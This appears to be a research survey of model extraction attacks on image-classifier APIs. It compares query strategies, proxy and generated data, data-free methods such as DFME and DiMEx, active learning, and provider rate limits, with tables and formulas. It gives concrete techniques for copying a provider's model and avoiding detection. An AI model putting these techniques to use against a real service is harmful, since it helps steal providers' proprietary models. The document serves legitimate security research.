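Suppose the target gives a photograph of a husky the scores husky 0.994, wolf 0.005 and malamute 0.001. At $T=4$ these become about 0.69, 0.18 and 0.12. The label is still husky, but the substitute can now learn that the picture looks somewhat like a wolf. Serving scores at $T=4$ raised the substitute's accuracy by 4.7 points on CIFAR-100 but lowered it by one point on CIFAR-10, apparently because the target's ranking of the nine unlikely classes contained little useful information.

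The choice of query images probably explains part of the disagreement over CIFAR-10. Ullah and Khojasteh sent the target the kind of picture it had been trained to classify, and it gave nearly all of them a near-certain score for one class. Atli and colleagues sent it ImageNet photographs, many of which belonged to none of its ten classes. If the target splits its score for a teapot between ship and frog, the copier learns more from that split than from the winning label alone. The two experiments also used different networks and training methods, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the images.

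Hiding scores hinders a copier with unrelated photographs much more than one with good images. Oliynyk and colleagues used 45,000 CIFAR-10 images and only hard labels to train a substitute that agreed with its target on 96.84% of test images.

### Hiding the architecture

Researchers disagree about how much a copier gains from knowing the target's architecture. Zhao and colleagues write that the choice of architecture for the substitute "fundamentally determines" whether extraction can succeed. That could be true even if matching the target's architecture were unimportant, because some architectures learn a task better than others.

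The experiments in *Attackers Can Do Better* suggest that an attacker can copy a model without matching its architecture. One of the targets was SimpleNet, a small network with about 5 million weights. Oliynyk and colleagues copied it with another SimpleNet and with two larger networks from the widely used ResNet family, using CIFAR-10 images as queries. After 45,000 queries, the SimpleNet substitute had a fidelity of 90.61%, compared with 91.71% for ResNet-18 and 91.95% for ResNet-34. After 1,000 queries, it had reached 50.39% and the ResNets about 80%.

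The gap at 1,000 queries is weak evidence about architecture, because the researchers trained SimpleNet from scratch, whereas both ResNets were pre-trained on ImageNet. A network that already recognises edges, fur and wheels needs fewer examples to learn to identify trucks. *Evaluating Query Efficiency and Accuracy of Transfer Learning-based Model Extraction Attack* (2025) isolates this effect by comparing pre-trained substitutes with substitutes trained from scratch. The pre-trained substitutes had higher accuracy and fidelity at every number of queries, and their advantage was largest when queries were few.

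Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that copiers should choose an architecture to suit their own data instead of guessing the target's. The smaller ResNet-18 usually beat ResNet-34 with 1,000 queries, but ResNet-34 was better against all three targets with 45,000.

A mismatch can hinder copying more when the target did not start from a pre-trained model. Atli and colleagues copied a pre-trained ResNet-34 that classified traffic signs with 98.1% accuracy. A ResNet-34 substitute reached 94.8%, and VGG16, a pre-trained network of a different design, reached 90.1%. They then tried the same two substitutes on a five-layer target trained from scratch. This target was 91.5% accurate, but the substitutes reached only 54.5% and 56.2%.

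Despite this result, training an unusual network from scratch may not protect a provider against copying. Oliynyk and colleagues used pre-trained ResNets to copy a SimpleNet trained from scratch and got a fidelity above 91%. The clearest difference between the two experiments is again the query images, which were unrelated photographs in the first and pictures of the kind the target classifies in the second. The five-layer target also differed from the pre-trained one in architecture and training procedure, so its lack of pre-training may not be what made it hard to copy.

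The wider literature can't show how much secrecy hinders copying, because few researchers report the relevant facts. Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed 47 papers on copying image classifiers and found that only seven stated whether the target model was pre-trained.

Architecture matters more to someone who wants to fool the target because, as the same review notes, adversarial examples transfer better between models with the same architecture. Providers also can't always keep design details secret. Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Steal the Patch Size*, inferred undisclosed details of how several commercial vision-language models process pictures, using only the models' answers.

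### When the target starts from a public model

Many providers download a pre-trained model and adapt it to their task instead of designing their own network, and a copier can download the same model. In *Examining the Threat Landscape*, Raj and Varma (2024) asked whether starting from a pre-trained model makes a classifier easier to copy. They focused on *foundation models*, which are large models trained on enormous general collections of data.

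The researchers built targets from seven public models. Four were ResNets, pre-trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. The other three were vision transformers (ViTs), a newer kind of network that divides a picture into patches and compares them with one another. From smallest to largest, these were ViT-S/16, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16, all pre-trained on a larger version of ImageNet with 14 million pictures. The researchers adapted each model to three tasks: CIFAR-10, the 256 object classes of Caltech-256, and the 67 kinds of indoor scene in Indoor-67.

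The copier sent 5,000 random ImageNet photographs to each target and received only hard labels. It trained a substitute on 4,500 of them and used the other 500 to choose the training settings. In the main experiment, the substitute was a ViT-L/16 for every target.

Raj and Varma first trained only the last layer of each target, a common way to adapt a foundation model with little compute. On CIFAR-10, the substitute's fidelity was 94.28% for the ViT-L/16 target but only 73.20% for the ResNet-18 target. The figures were 60.52% and 40.22% on Indoor-67, and 62.94% and 46.23% on Caltech-256. Raj and Varma concluded that foundation models may be a poor choice for commercial APIs because they are easier to steal.

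Their explanation is that the target and the substitute share most of what they know. When only the last layer is trained, the target computes

$$f(x) = \arg\max_k \big(w_k\cdot\phi(x) + b_k\big),$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the list of features that the public model extracts from the picture, and $w_k$ and $b_k$ are the weights and bias that the provider has trained for class $k$. ViT-L/16 has about 303 million parameters, but its feature list has only 1,024 numbers. For ten classes, the provider's own contribution is therefore 10 × 1,025, or 10,250 numbers. A copier who starts from the same public model already has everything else.

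Raj and Varma then repeated the experiment, leaving out ViT-L/16, with targets in which they had retrained every layer. The CIFAR-10 results look very different.

| Target | Accuracy, last layer trained | Fidelity of substitute | Accuracy, all layers trained | Fidelity of substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.74% | 73.20% | 96.54% | 90.89% |
| ResNet-34 | 81.96% | 77.85% | 97.41% | 93.96% |
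| ResNet-50 | 80.24% | 71.56% | 97.62% | 93.80% |
| ResNet-101 | 84.64% | 75.39% | 98.42% | 93.10% |
| ViT-S/16 | 86.38% | 82.31% | 98.33% | 94.01% |
| ViT-B/16 | 94.12% | 91.10% | 98.33% | 91.06% |
| ViT-L/16 | 97.61% | 94.28% | not tested | not tested |

The advantage of copying a foundation model has almost disappeared. ResNet-18 and ViT-B/16 are now 0.17 points apart, and three of the four ResNets are easier to match than ViT-B/16. Fidelity for ResNet-18 rose by almost 18 points when all the layers were retrained. If a shared starting point were the main cause of the advantage, retraining should have made the targets harder to copy, because it moves them away from the public model.

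A simpler explanation is that accurate targets are easier to match, as Oliynyk and colleagues also found. Two models that are both nearly always right must nearly always agree. When only the last layer was trained, the ResNets made many more mistakes than the larger ViTs. Across the seven CIFAR-10 targets, ordered from least to most accurate, fidelity rises at every step except one. Among the fully retrained targets, ResNet-101, ViT-S/16 and ViT-B/16 all have an accuracy of about 98.4%, and one ViT is slightly easier to copy than the ResNet while the other is slightly harder.

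The target's accuracy doesn't fully explain how closely the substitute matches it either. Retraining all of ResNet-18 raised its accuracy on Indoor-67 from 54.70% to 75.60%, but the substitute's fidelity rose by only about one point. On Caltech-256, the fully retrained ViT-B/16 was the most accurate target, at 95.14%, but the substitute matched it less often than it matched the 86%-accurate ResNet-50. These tasks have many more classes, so 4,500 photographs provide on average only 67 examples per class for Indoor-67 and 18 for Caltech-256. The substitute may have had too few examples to learn from, however accurate the target was.

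The paper's supplementary experiments test the shared starting point more directly by giving the substitute the same public model as the target. For ViT-S/16 with only its last layer trained, this worked better than using the much larger ViT-L/16 on all three tasks, including Indoor-67, where fidelity was 58.73% with the shared model and 49.70% with ViT-L/16. For ResNet-18, the shared model did worse than ViT-L/16 on two of the three tasks, including CIFAR-10, where fidelity was 69.42% compared with 73.20%.

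Starting from the same public model as the target seems to help when that model is good, but a copier does better with a strong public model than with a weak one that the target also started from. Small differences in these results deserve little weight, because the fidelity of a ViT-L/16 substitute for a ViT-L/16 target differs by up to two points between the two sets of results.

Fidelity also makes the ResNet targets look safer than they were. The ResNet-34 target with only its last layer trained was 81.96% accurate on CIFAR-10, while its substitute was 88.92% accurate. The two disagreed so often partly because the substitute correctly classified images that the target got wrong, which would benefit someone stealing the model.

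Raj and Varma write that providers must choose between higher accuracy and better protection. On CIFAR-10, a provider who replaced the ViT-L/16 target with the easily confused ResNet-18 would lose almost 17 points of accuracy. Retraining all of ResNet-18 would recover nearly all of that loss, but the copier's substitute model would then agree with it on about 91% of images.

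## Why are the training images out of reach, and what can replace them?

Providers don't release their training images because they want to protect people's privacy and their own investment, so anyone copying the model has to send the API other images. The choice of images greatly affects how many queries it takes to make a good copy.

### Privacy, law and money

A photograph of a face identifies someone directly. A medical scan may do so through the name or date stored with it, and it also reveals information about the person's health. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, information about an identifiable person is personal data, and an organisation needs a legal ground, such as consent, to share it. The regulation protects health data more strictly. In the United States, the privacy rule under HIPAA, a 1996 health-insurance law, restricts what hospitals and insurers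 can disclose about patients. One way they can release records is by removing the identifying details listed in the rule, including full-face photographs.

These rules apply to the provider as well as the copier. A company that trained a classifier on a hospital's scans may be unable to publish those scans even if it wants to, whereas it can choose whether to keep the weights secret. The rules do allow some releases. For example, the retinal photographs that Atli and colleagues used in their experiments come from a public competition on the website Kaggle.

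Pictures of tulips or traffic signs raise few privacy concerns, but a provider may still want to keep them from rivals. *Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2018) describes a typical provider as having experts label its images, which makes the collection more valuable.

A company can keep its dog photographs private, but a copier can still find similar ones on the web, where the company may have found its own. Oliynyk and colleagues list it as an open question how often training data comes from public sources that a copier could also use. Images protected by privacy law are harder to replace than those kept secret for commercial reasons, because the law that protects one clinic's scans also protects other clinics' scans.

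### Four levels of access to data

Oliynyk and colleagues sort extraction methods by the images available to the copier.

| Level | What the copier has | Example for a dog-breed classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Images from the same distribution as the training images | More photographs from the provider's own collection |
| Problem-domain | Images that suit the task but come from a different distribution | Dog photographs from the web |
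| Non-problem-domain | Images that do not suit the task | Photographs of furniture, food and streets |
| Data-free | No real images for training the substitute | Computer-generated pictures |

Original data is the same as in-distribution data, and the two middle levels are both kinds of proxy data.

The borders between these types of data are less clear in practice. Researchers often split a public collection in half, train the target on one half and give the other half to the copier. Oliynyk and colleagues count the copier's half as original data, although the copier never sees a training image. A large general collection will also contain a few images of dogs. Oliynyk and colleagues still count it as non-problem-domain data, because in every paper they reviewed, more than half of the images in such collections were unrelated to the task.

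Problem-domain data is the least studied of the four levels, even though Oliynyk and colleagues think it may be the most practical for image classifiers. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Guardian*, consider data-free extraction more practical, because a target's training data is hard to obtain and public collections differ from it. Which view is right depends on the classifier. Someone copying a dog-breed classifier, for example, can download plenty of dog photos and would have little reason to generate them.

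### Sending unrelated photographs

Orekondy and colleagues showed that a copier can copy a classifier surprisingly well using photographs chosen for no particular task. Their copier did not know the target's architecture, had none of its training images and did not know what its classes stood for. When copying a bird classifier, it would receive 200 probabilities for each picture without knowing that they referred to birds.

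The researchers trained four target models, each starting from a ResNet-34 pre-trained on ImageNet. The tasks were to recognise 256 kinds of everyday object, 200 bird species, 67 kinds of indoor scene and five grades of diabetic eye disease. The copier drew photographs at random from ImageNet's 1.2 million, sent them to a target, and trained another pre-trained network to reproduce its scores. ImageNet includes 42% of the object classes and 15% of the scenes, but only 1% of the bird species and none of the eye-disease grades.

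Atli and colleagues later repeated the experiment on three of these tasks, using 100,000 ImageNet photographs, and added two tasks of their own. The table shows accuracy in both studies.

| Task | Original: target | Original: substitute | Repeat: target | Repeat: substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 78.8% | 75.4% | 74.6% | 72.2% |
| Bird species | 76.5% | 68.0% | 77.2% | 70.9% |
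| Eye disease | 58.1% | 47.7% | 71.1% | 53.5% |
| Traffic signs | not tested | not tested | 98.1% | 94.8% |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | not tested | not tested | 94.6% | 88.2% |

The bird result is less remarkable than the 1% overlap suggests. ImageNet contains many birds, though not under the same species names, and Atli and colleagues note that it shares whole families of classes with both the bird collection and CIFAR-10. The traffic signs and retinal photographs are better tests because neither collection shares any classes with ImageNet. The traffic-sign substitute did very well. The eye-disease substitute did much worse, though in the original experiment it still scored 47.7%, compared with 20% for guessing.

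These figures are also less stable than they look. When Atli and colleagues compared full scores with hard labels, their substitute bird classifier reached only 54.8% with full scores, 16 percentage points below the result in the table.

Choosing photos at random can waste queries, for instance by sending hundreds of dog photos to a bird classifier. Orekondy and colleagues therefore also tried a strategy that uses the target's answers to decide which photos to send next. It groups the photos by their ImageNet labels and draws more often from groups that have produced high rewards. A photo gets a higher reward if the target is confident about it, which suggests that it resembles the training images, and if the substitute's prediction is far from the target's. A third reward is given for variety, so that the copier does not keep collecting examples of one class. The strategy reduced the number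 of queries needed in some settings but not all. The researchers also made what they call a reasonable copy of a commercial image-analysis API for as little as $30.

### How much depends on the right photographs?

Atli and colleagues confirmed that the method works but objected that its success depends on assumptions that favour the copier, who had a pre-trained network, an unlimited supply of natural photographs and the target's full scores. Their results for hard labels and for targets trained from scratch, described earlier, show how much worse the copies can be without these advantages.

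They also tested a bad choice of pictures by sending retinal photographs to the other four targets, and the substitutes' accuracy ranged from 3.9% to 41.9%. Retinal photographs all look much alike, so each target probably returned only a small part of its range of possible answers.

Even among 100,000 ImageNet photographs, the CIFAR-10 target labelled few as horses or deer, so the substitute had few examples of either. The substitute recognised 79% of horses and 92% of trucks, while the target recognised 96% of each. A copier could reduce the problem by looking for more pictures that the target labels as horses.

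Unrelated photographs can also expose the copier. Atli and colleagues trained a detector to distinguish ImageNet photographs from the images each service normally receives. It caught 99% of the copier's queries to the eye-disease and traffic-sign classifiers and wrongly flagged 1% of legitimate ones. For the everyday-object classifier it was nearly useless, catching 63% of the copier's queries while flagging 44% of legitimate ones, because ordinary customers send similar photographs.

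Atli and colleagues still conclude that extraction is a serious threat. They consider it unrealistic to assume that a copier lacks suitable pictures, because a copier would know what the classifier is for and could get such pictures from search engines or data vendors. Those pictures would make a better copy, and the detector could not distinguish them from a customer's. The argument is convincing for pictures of dogs and furniture but weaker for pictures that privacy law tries to keep off the web, although some of those do become public.

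In *Data-Free Model Extraction*, Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) measured how closely the copier's images need to match the target model's training images. They trained a target model on CIFAR-10 to 95.5% accuracy, then copied it using three other image collections.

| Pictures sent to the CIFAR-10 target | Best accuracy of the substitute |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-100: other animals, vehicles and objects | 93.5% |
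| SVHN: photographs of house numbers | 66.6% |
| MNIST: handwritten digits | 37.2% |

CIFAR-100 worked so well partly because it comes from the same larger collection as CIFAR-10. The copier's choice of images mattered less when the task was easier. Random noise was enough to train a substitute for a house-number classifier to 84% accuracy. Truong and colleagues suggest that for complex tasks, finding a good proxy collection may cost nearly as much as training a classifier from scratch, but they did not calculate either cost.

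### Generating the pictures instead

The same paper proposes DFME, a method that needs no photographs. It adds a third network, the *generator*, which turns a list of random numbers into a picture. The copier trains the generator to produce pictures for which the target and the substitute give different outputs, and trains the substitute to match the target's outputs on those pictures. As the substitute improves, the generator has to produce new pictures for which the outputs still differ.

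In symbols, with $f$ for the target, $\hat f$ for the substitute, $G$ for the generator and $r$ for the random numbers, the copier is trying to solve

$$\min_{\hat f}\ \max_{G}\ \mathbb{E}_{r\sim \mathcal N(0,I)}\Big[\mathcal L\big(f(G(r)),\,\hat f(G(r))\big)\Big].$$

The loss $\mathcal L$ measures how far apart the two models' answers are, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many random pictures. Training adjusts the generator's weights to increase this average and the substitute's weights to reduce it. The pictures don't have to be recognisable to a person.

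Truong and colleagues found that the choice of loss matters a great deal. The usual choice in distillation, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, has gradients that shrink towards zero as the substitute approaches the target, which leaves the generator with little to learn from. They instead compared the raw numbers that a classifier computes before turning them into probabilities:

$$\mathcal L(x)=\sum_{k}\lvert v_k-s_k\rvert ,$$

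where $v_k$ is the target's raw number for class $k$ and $s_k$ is the substitute's. This change raised the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 substitute from 76.7% to 88.1%.

An API returns probabilities, but the copier can recover a good approximation of the raw numbers behind them. The logarithm of each probability equals the raw number minus a constant that is the same for every class. The raw numbers of the classifiers tested averaged almost exactly zero, so subtracting the mean of the logarithms removes the constant. For the husky scores of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, the logarithms are about −0.36, −1.39 and −3.00, and the recovered numbers are 1.22, 0.19 and −1.42. Skipping this correction reduced the substitute's accuracy to 73.2%. This form of DFME needs the full set of scores, so it does not suit an API that returns only hard labels.

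### A gradient the API does not provide

Training the substitute is straightforward because the copier has the substitute's weights and can calculate how each one affects the loss. The generator is harder to train, since the copier needs to know how changing a picture would change the disagreement between the substitute and the target. That depends partly on the target's gradients, which the API does not return.

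DFME estimates the missing gradient with a method called *forward differences*. The copier queries the target with a picture $x$, changes the picture slightly in a random direction $u$, and queries again. If the disagreement has grown, the generator should move that way. If it has shrunk, the generator should move the opposite way. With $m$ random directions, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\nabla}\mathcal L(x)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d\,\frac{\mathcal L(x+\varepsilon u_i)-\mathcal L(x)}{\varepsilon}\,u_i ,$$

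where $\varepsilon$ is the size of the change and $d$ is the number of values in a picture, which is 3,072 for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. The copier can then pass the estimate back through the generator, whose weights they know.

Testing every value in the picture separately would take more than 3,000 queries per picture. Truong and colleagues tested a single random direction instead, which took two queries per picture. The resulting estimate is extremely rough. In 3,072 dimensions, it typically lies about 89 degrees from the true gradient, but an angle just under 90 degrees is enough to train the substitute. When the researchers reversed half of the estimates at random, the substitute's accuracy never rose above 20%.

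DFME's change of $\varepsilon = 0.001$ could be too small for a real API. A standard PNG file stores each colour value as one of 256 levels, which are about 0.008 apart on DFME's scale from −1 to 1, so rounding would erase most of the change. A copier who had to upload ordinary picture files would probably need a larger change.

### Why it takes millions of queries

Each round of DFME has one training step for the generator and five for the substitute. Every step uses a batch of 256 pictures.

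| Part of the round | Calculation | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| One generator step | 256 pictures × 2 queries | 512 |
| Five substitute steps | 5 × 256 pictures × 1 query | 1,280 |
| Whole round | | 1,792 |

The researchers allowed 20 million queries for CIFAR-10, enough for about 11,160 rounds. This budget equals 400 queries for each image in CIFAR-10's training set and would have cost about $26,000 at Amazon's 2019 rate.

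Most queries are used to train the substitute on new pictures in every step, and less than a third are used to estimate gradients. The copier pays for each prediction, uses it once and discards it. The generator also starts with random weights, so its first pictures are noise, and the target's predictions on noise give little information about how it classifies real photographs.

Better gradient estimates do not solve the problem, because they require more queries. The substitute needed about 10 million queries to reach 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with one random direction per picture, and 20 million with ten.

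After 20 million queries, the CIFAR-10 substitute was 88.1% accurate, compared with 95.5% for the target. Another 10 million queries raised its accuracy to 89.9%. For house numbers, the substitute reached 95.2% after 2 million queries, compared with 96.2% for the target, but random noise alone had given 84% on this task. These totals exclude the queries used to find good training settings, and the researchers warn that the results can be sensitive to those settings.

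Another group developed a similar method, MAZE, at about the same time. It also trains a generator against a substitute and estimates gradients from queries, but uses the Kullback–Leibler loss. Truong and colleagues report only 45.6% accuracy for MAZE on CIFAR-10. This figure is poor evidence of how well MAZE works, because they tried to rebuild it without its code and say they could not match the accuracy its developers had reported.

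### Getting more from each query

Later researchers found ways to train the generator without estimating the target's gradient. One is to train two substitutes and have the generator make pictures on which they disagree. Because the copier has both substitutes' weights, the gradient can be calculated exactly, without queries. DisGUIDE, a method of this kind, also saves earlier queries and trains on them again, according to *CaBaGe* (2024). Another method, IDEAL, is designed for small query budgets and sends only the generated pictures that the substitute classifies most confidently.

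Yang and colleagues compared several data-free methods while testing a defense. The table shows accuracy without the defense, after 10 million queries for CIFAR-100 and 20 million for the other two collections.

| Collection | Target | DFME | Dual Student | DisGUIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.5% | 88.1% | 91.4% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.5% | 26.5% | 46.5% | 69.5% |
| ImageNet | 62.1% | 23.8% | 45.9% | 61.6% |

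DFME's success with ten classes clearly did not carry over to harder tasks, and the methods with two substitutes did much better. The exact figures are less certain. The CIFAR-10 figures for DFME and MAZE exactly match those that Truong and colleagues published, so they may not be an independent check. DisGUIDE's near-perfect result on ImageNet is also surprising, because the method fell nine points short on the smaller CIFAR-100, though with half as many queries.

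Even with these improvements, Oliynyk and colleagues found that methods using generated pictures usually need millions of queries, whereas most experiments in the papers they reviewed used fewer than 50,000.

### Starting with a generator that already works

Diffusion models offered a way to avoid the early noise. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting with random noise and removing it in steps, usually guided by a written prompt. Its developers have already trained it on a vast collection of real, captioned pictures, so a copier can get realistic images from the start.

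*Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* takes the most direct approach by generating images with Stable Diffusion, a public diffusion model. The researchers used prompts such as "a photo of a" followed by a class name. They made 200,000 pictures for each task, shrank them to the right size and trained a substitute on them, using the class names as labels. They then queried the target for the first time, sending it a small, class-balanced selection of the pictures, and trained the substitute further on the hard labels it returned.

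On CIFAR-10, the substitute was already 80.6% accurate before the first query. Its accuracy rose to 81.5% after 5,000 queries and 87.9% after 200,000, compared with about 94% for the target. One passage in the paper gives 87% for 5,000 queries, but 81.5% appears in the main results and fits better with the 84.2% reported for 10,000.

These results are stronger evidence about Stable Diffusion than about extraction. The classifier had almost all of its final accuracy before the 5,000 queries, when it had received no answers from the target and so could not be a copy of it. When the researchers left out the initial training and relied on the queries, accuracy was only 47.9%. With 5,000 sets of confidence scores instead of hard labels, accuracy rose to 88.8%, so in that version the target's answers did improve the substitute substantially. The paper does not report fidelity, which would be a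 more direct test.

The comparison with older methods is lopsided for the same reason. DFME starts with an untrained generator and an untrained substitute, while the newer method starts with a classifier that is already right four times out of five. Given 5,000 queries, DFME scored 10.5% on CIFAR-10, about the same as guessing. At DFME's original settings, 5,000 queries would cover fewer than three of its rounds.

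The newer method also requires the names of the target's classes, which Orekondy and colleagues' method did not. Most APIs return class names, so this is a mild assumption. The diffusion model must also be able to generate good images of every class, which is a bigger limitation. On CIFAR-100, where the classes are more numerous and more specific, accuracy before any queries was only 45.5%.

### Searching inside a diffusion model

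*DiMEx* (Thesia and Suthar, 2026) instead leaves Stable Diffusion's weights unchanged and searches its *latent space* for pictures that are hard for the target to classify. Each picture in this space corresponds to a list of 16,384 numbers that Stable Diffusion can decode into an image.

Searching through that many numbers directly would take too many queries. DiMEx instead chooses a much shorter list and multiplies it by a fixed random matrix to get all 16,384. It decodes the result, sends the picture to the target, and scores the answer by its *entropy*:

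$$H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k ,$$

where $p_k$ is the target's probability for class $k$. Entropy is zero when the target is certain and highest when it considers every class equally likely. The husky scores of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 have an entropy of about 0.75, compared with a maximum of 1.10 for three classes. A high value suggests that the picture lies near a border between classes, where its label is most informative.

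After each answer, a statistical model predicts which untried lists are likely to give high entropy, and the copier tries one of those next. DiMEx also makes slightly different pictures around each choice and sends those too, so the substitute can learn the shape of the border and not just one point on it.

Thesia and Suthar report fidelity for ResNet-18 substitutes copying ResNet-34 targets. These are their results with hard labels.

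| Task | Queries | Knockoff Nets | DFME | DiMEx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 2,000 | 45.2% | 35.6% | 52.1% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 100,000 | 91.2% | 94.1% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,000 | 35.4% | 25.1% | 41.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100,000 | 79.2% | 85.2% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,000 | 15.0% | 5.0% | 20.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100,000 | 55.0% | 40.0% | 59.4% |

DiMEx clearly leads at 2,000 queries, but even the best of its three substitutes disagrees with its target on nearly half of the test images. By 100,000 queries, DFME has overtaken DiMEx on house numbers and CIFAR-10, as it has on traffic signs. DiMEx keeps its lead on CIFAR-100, where an untrained generator has the most to learn.

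Thesia and Suthar's figures for DFME are hard to believe. Truong and colleagues needed about 10 million queries to reach 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10, even with full scores. Thesia and Suthar report 85.2% agreement after 100,000 queries with hard labels, which would be enough for only 55 of DFME's original rounds. They also report 62.3% for DFME after 10,000 queries, whereas in the 2025 experiments with Stable Diffusion it did no better than guessing after 5,000. The difference between accuracy and agreement is too small to explain these gaps. Thesia and Suthar may have changed DFME to make it far more efficient, but in that case they did not compare against the published method.

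It is also unclear how DiMEx obtained its hard-label results. Its search maximises entropy, but a hard label gives one class a probability of 1 and the rest 0, so the entropy is always zero. The published algorithm does not include another quantity to maximise in this case. With full scores, for which the method makes sense as described, DiMEx reached 65.4% on house numbers after 2,000 queries, compared with 42.8% for DFME.

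### Is extraction with a diffusion model data-free?

Both diffusion methods train their substitutes without real photographs, but they rely on a generator that learned from a huge number of them. Researchers disagree about whether this counts as data-free. A strict definition excludes real data at every stage, while a looser one excludes it only from the substitute's training. Oliynyk and colleagues adopt the looser definition, but they acknowledge that a copier who trains a generator on unrelated photographs needs the same data as one who sends those photographs to the target.

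Some researchers define "data-free" much more strictly. An earlier method for hard labels, DFMS-HL, trained its generator using artificial images of random shapes on coloured backgrounds. *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* (2023) objects that using even these images "breaks the truly data-free setting". That standard clearly rules out Stable Diffusion.

The looser definition is a reasonable description of what the copier has to collect, because anyone can download Stable Diffusion and use it without owning any photographs. But it is misleading when used to compare methods. DFME uses a large share of its queries to learn what a useful picture looks like. A diffusion model has already learned this from real images, so comparing the methods by query count alone credits the newer one with savings that came from that training.

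The distinction also matters for privacy. A diffusion model can generate pictures of dogs, trucks and birds because the public web has many of them, but a copier could download real ones just as easily. The model is likely to be much less useful for pictures that are rare in public collections, such as certain medical scans, which are the ones a copier most needs to replace. DFME does not depend on public images, but its published successes are on small pictures with ten classes and took millions of queries.

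## How good a copy can a limited number of queries buy?

A copier with suitable photographs can build a close copy of a simple image classifier from a few thousand answers. With less suitable images, the copy may be worse even after tens of thousands of answers. Oliynyk and colleagues distinguish the number of queries a method needs from the query budget, the number that outside circumstances allow. For instance, DFME needs about 20 million queries to copy a ten-class classifier, so someone who can send only 50,000 can't use it. Oliynyk and colleagues call for more experiments with severely limited copiers, which would show how dangerous extraction is in practice.

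### What limits the budget besides price

Providers limit how fast each customer can send images. By default, Google Cloud accepts up to 1,800 images a minute per project for label detection. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition endpoints and quotas* lists a limit of 50 requests a second per account in Northern Virginia, Oregon and Ireland, and 5 a second in most other regions. Microsoft's *limits and quotas* lists a cap of 10,000 predictions a month for the free version of Custom Vision. Paying customers have no monthly cap but can make at most 20 predictions a second. These limits result in the following waiting times.

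| Service | Default limit | Time for 45,000 images | Time for 20 million images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google label detection | 1,800 a minute | 25 minutes | 8 days |
| Amazon label detection, three fastest regions | 50 a second | 15 minutes | 5 days |
| Amazon label detection, most other regions | 5 a second | 2.5 hours | 46 days |
| Microsoft Custom Vision, paid | 20 a second | 38 minutes | 12 days |
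| Microsoft Custom Vision, free | 10,000 a month | over 4 months | 167 years |

A copier who needs 45,000 answers could therefore get them from any of the paid services in an afternoon. The quotas hinder only methods that need millions of answers, and customers of Google and Amazon can ask for higher quotas. Google Cloud says its quotas are meant to share the service fairly and prevent overload, and it does not mention copying.

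Someone copying a custom classifier through its owner's website may face a tighter limit. The owner might notice the queries using up their allowance, and could also restrict how many pictures each visitor submits.

Computation also constrains the copier. Training one network on 45,000 small pictures is a modest job, but a copier who wants to use fewer queries may have to train a dozen networks in turn, using each to choose the next images to send. Zhao and colleagues therefore describe a trade-off between queries, computation and fidelity.

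### Choosing which images to send

*Active learning* is a way to train a classifier when images are plentiful but labels are expensive. The learner trains on a few labelled images, picks the unlabelled images whose labels would improve it most, gets those labels, and repeats. In model extraction, the target model supplies the labels.

Pal, Gupta and colleagues applied this idea to a pool of 100,000 ImageNet photographs in *A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (2019). They later called the method ActiveThief. With a limit of 10,000 queries, the copier uses 2,000 for images to check the substitute and 1,000 for a random first batch, then sends the remaining 7,000 in ten rounds of 700. In each round, the copier trains the substitute from scratch on all the answers so far, then runs it on every photograph still in the pool. Running it uses no queries because the copier owns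 the substitute.

The simplest way to choose the next 700 is by the entropy of the substitute's scores, a measure of how uncertain it is about each photograph. A weakness of this approach is that the most uncertain photographs may all be alike. The *k-center* strategy looks for variety instead, by picking the photograph whose scores are least like those of any photograph the target has already labelled:

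$$x^{*}=\arg\max_{x\in U}\ \min_{x'\in S}\ \lVert \hat f(x)-\hat f(x')\rVert^{2},$$

where $U$ is the pool of unlabelled photographs, $S$ is the set of labelled ones and $\hat f(x)$ is the substitute's list of probabilities for $x$.

Suppose the classes are husky, wolf and malamute, and the copier has two labelled photographs, which the substitute scores (0.90, 0.10, 0.00) and (0.10, 0.90, 0.00). A new photograph that scores (0.85, 0.15, 0.00) has a squared distance of 0.005 from the first, so labelling it would probably improve the substitute little. Another that scores (0.30, 0.20, 0.50) has a squared distance of 0.62 from the nearest labelled photograph. The copier sends this one to the API, adds it to $S$ and repeats the calculation to choose the next.

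A third strategy is to choose photographs near the border between two classes. For each photograph, the copier calculates the smallest change that would make the substitute give a different label, and prefers photographs that need only a tiny change. Pal and colleagues got their best results by using this test to make a shortlist, then using k-center to pick a varied selection from it.

They tested the strategies on four targets that returned only hard labels. The table compares the fidelity of substitutes trained on random photographs with that of substitutes trained on photographs selected by the combined strategy.

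| Target's task | Random, 10,000 | Chosen, 10,000 | Random, 30,000 | Chosen, 30,000 | Whole pool, 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 91.64% | 95.40% | 97.36% | 98.18% | 98.81% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 62.36% | 73.51% | 71.57% | 83.38% | 84.17% |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 63.75% | 61.52% | 76.82% | 78.36% | 81.57% |
| Traffic signs | 67.72% | 70.79% | 83.84% | 86.71% | 91.42% |

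Choosing photographs carefully made a big difference for clothing, where 10,000 chosen photographs produced a better copy than 30,000 random ones. It made almost no difference for CIFAR-10, probably because ImageNet has so many animals and vehicles that a random sample covers the CIFAR-10 classes well. Small differences in the table may also be due to chance, since the clothing substitute's fidelity fell from 83.24% to 80.83% when the budget for chosen photographs rose from 20,000 to 25,000.

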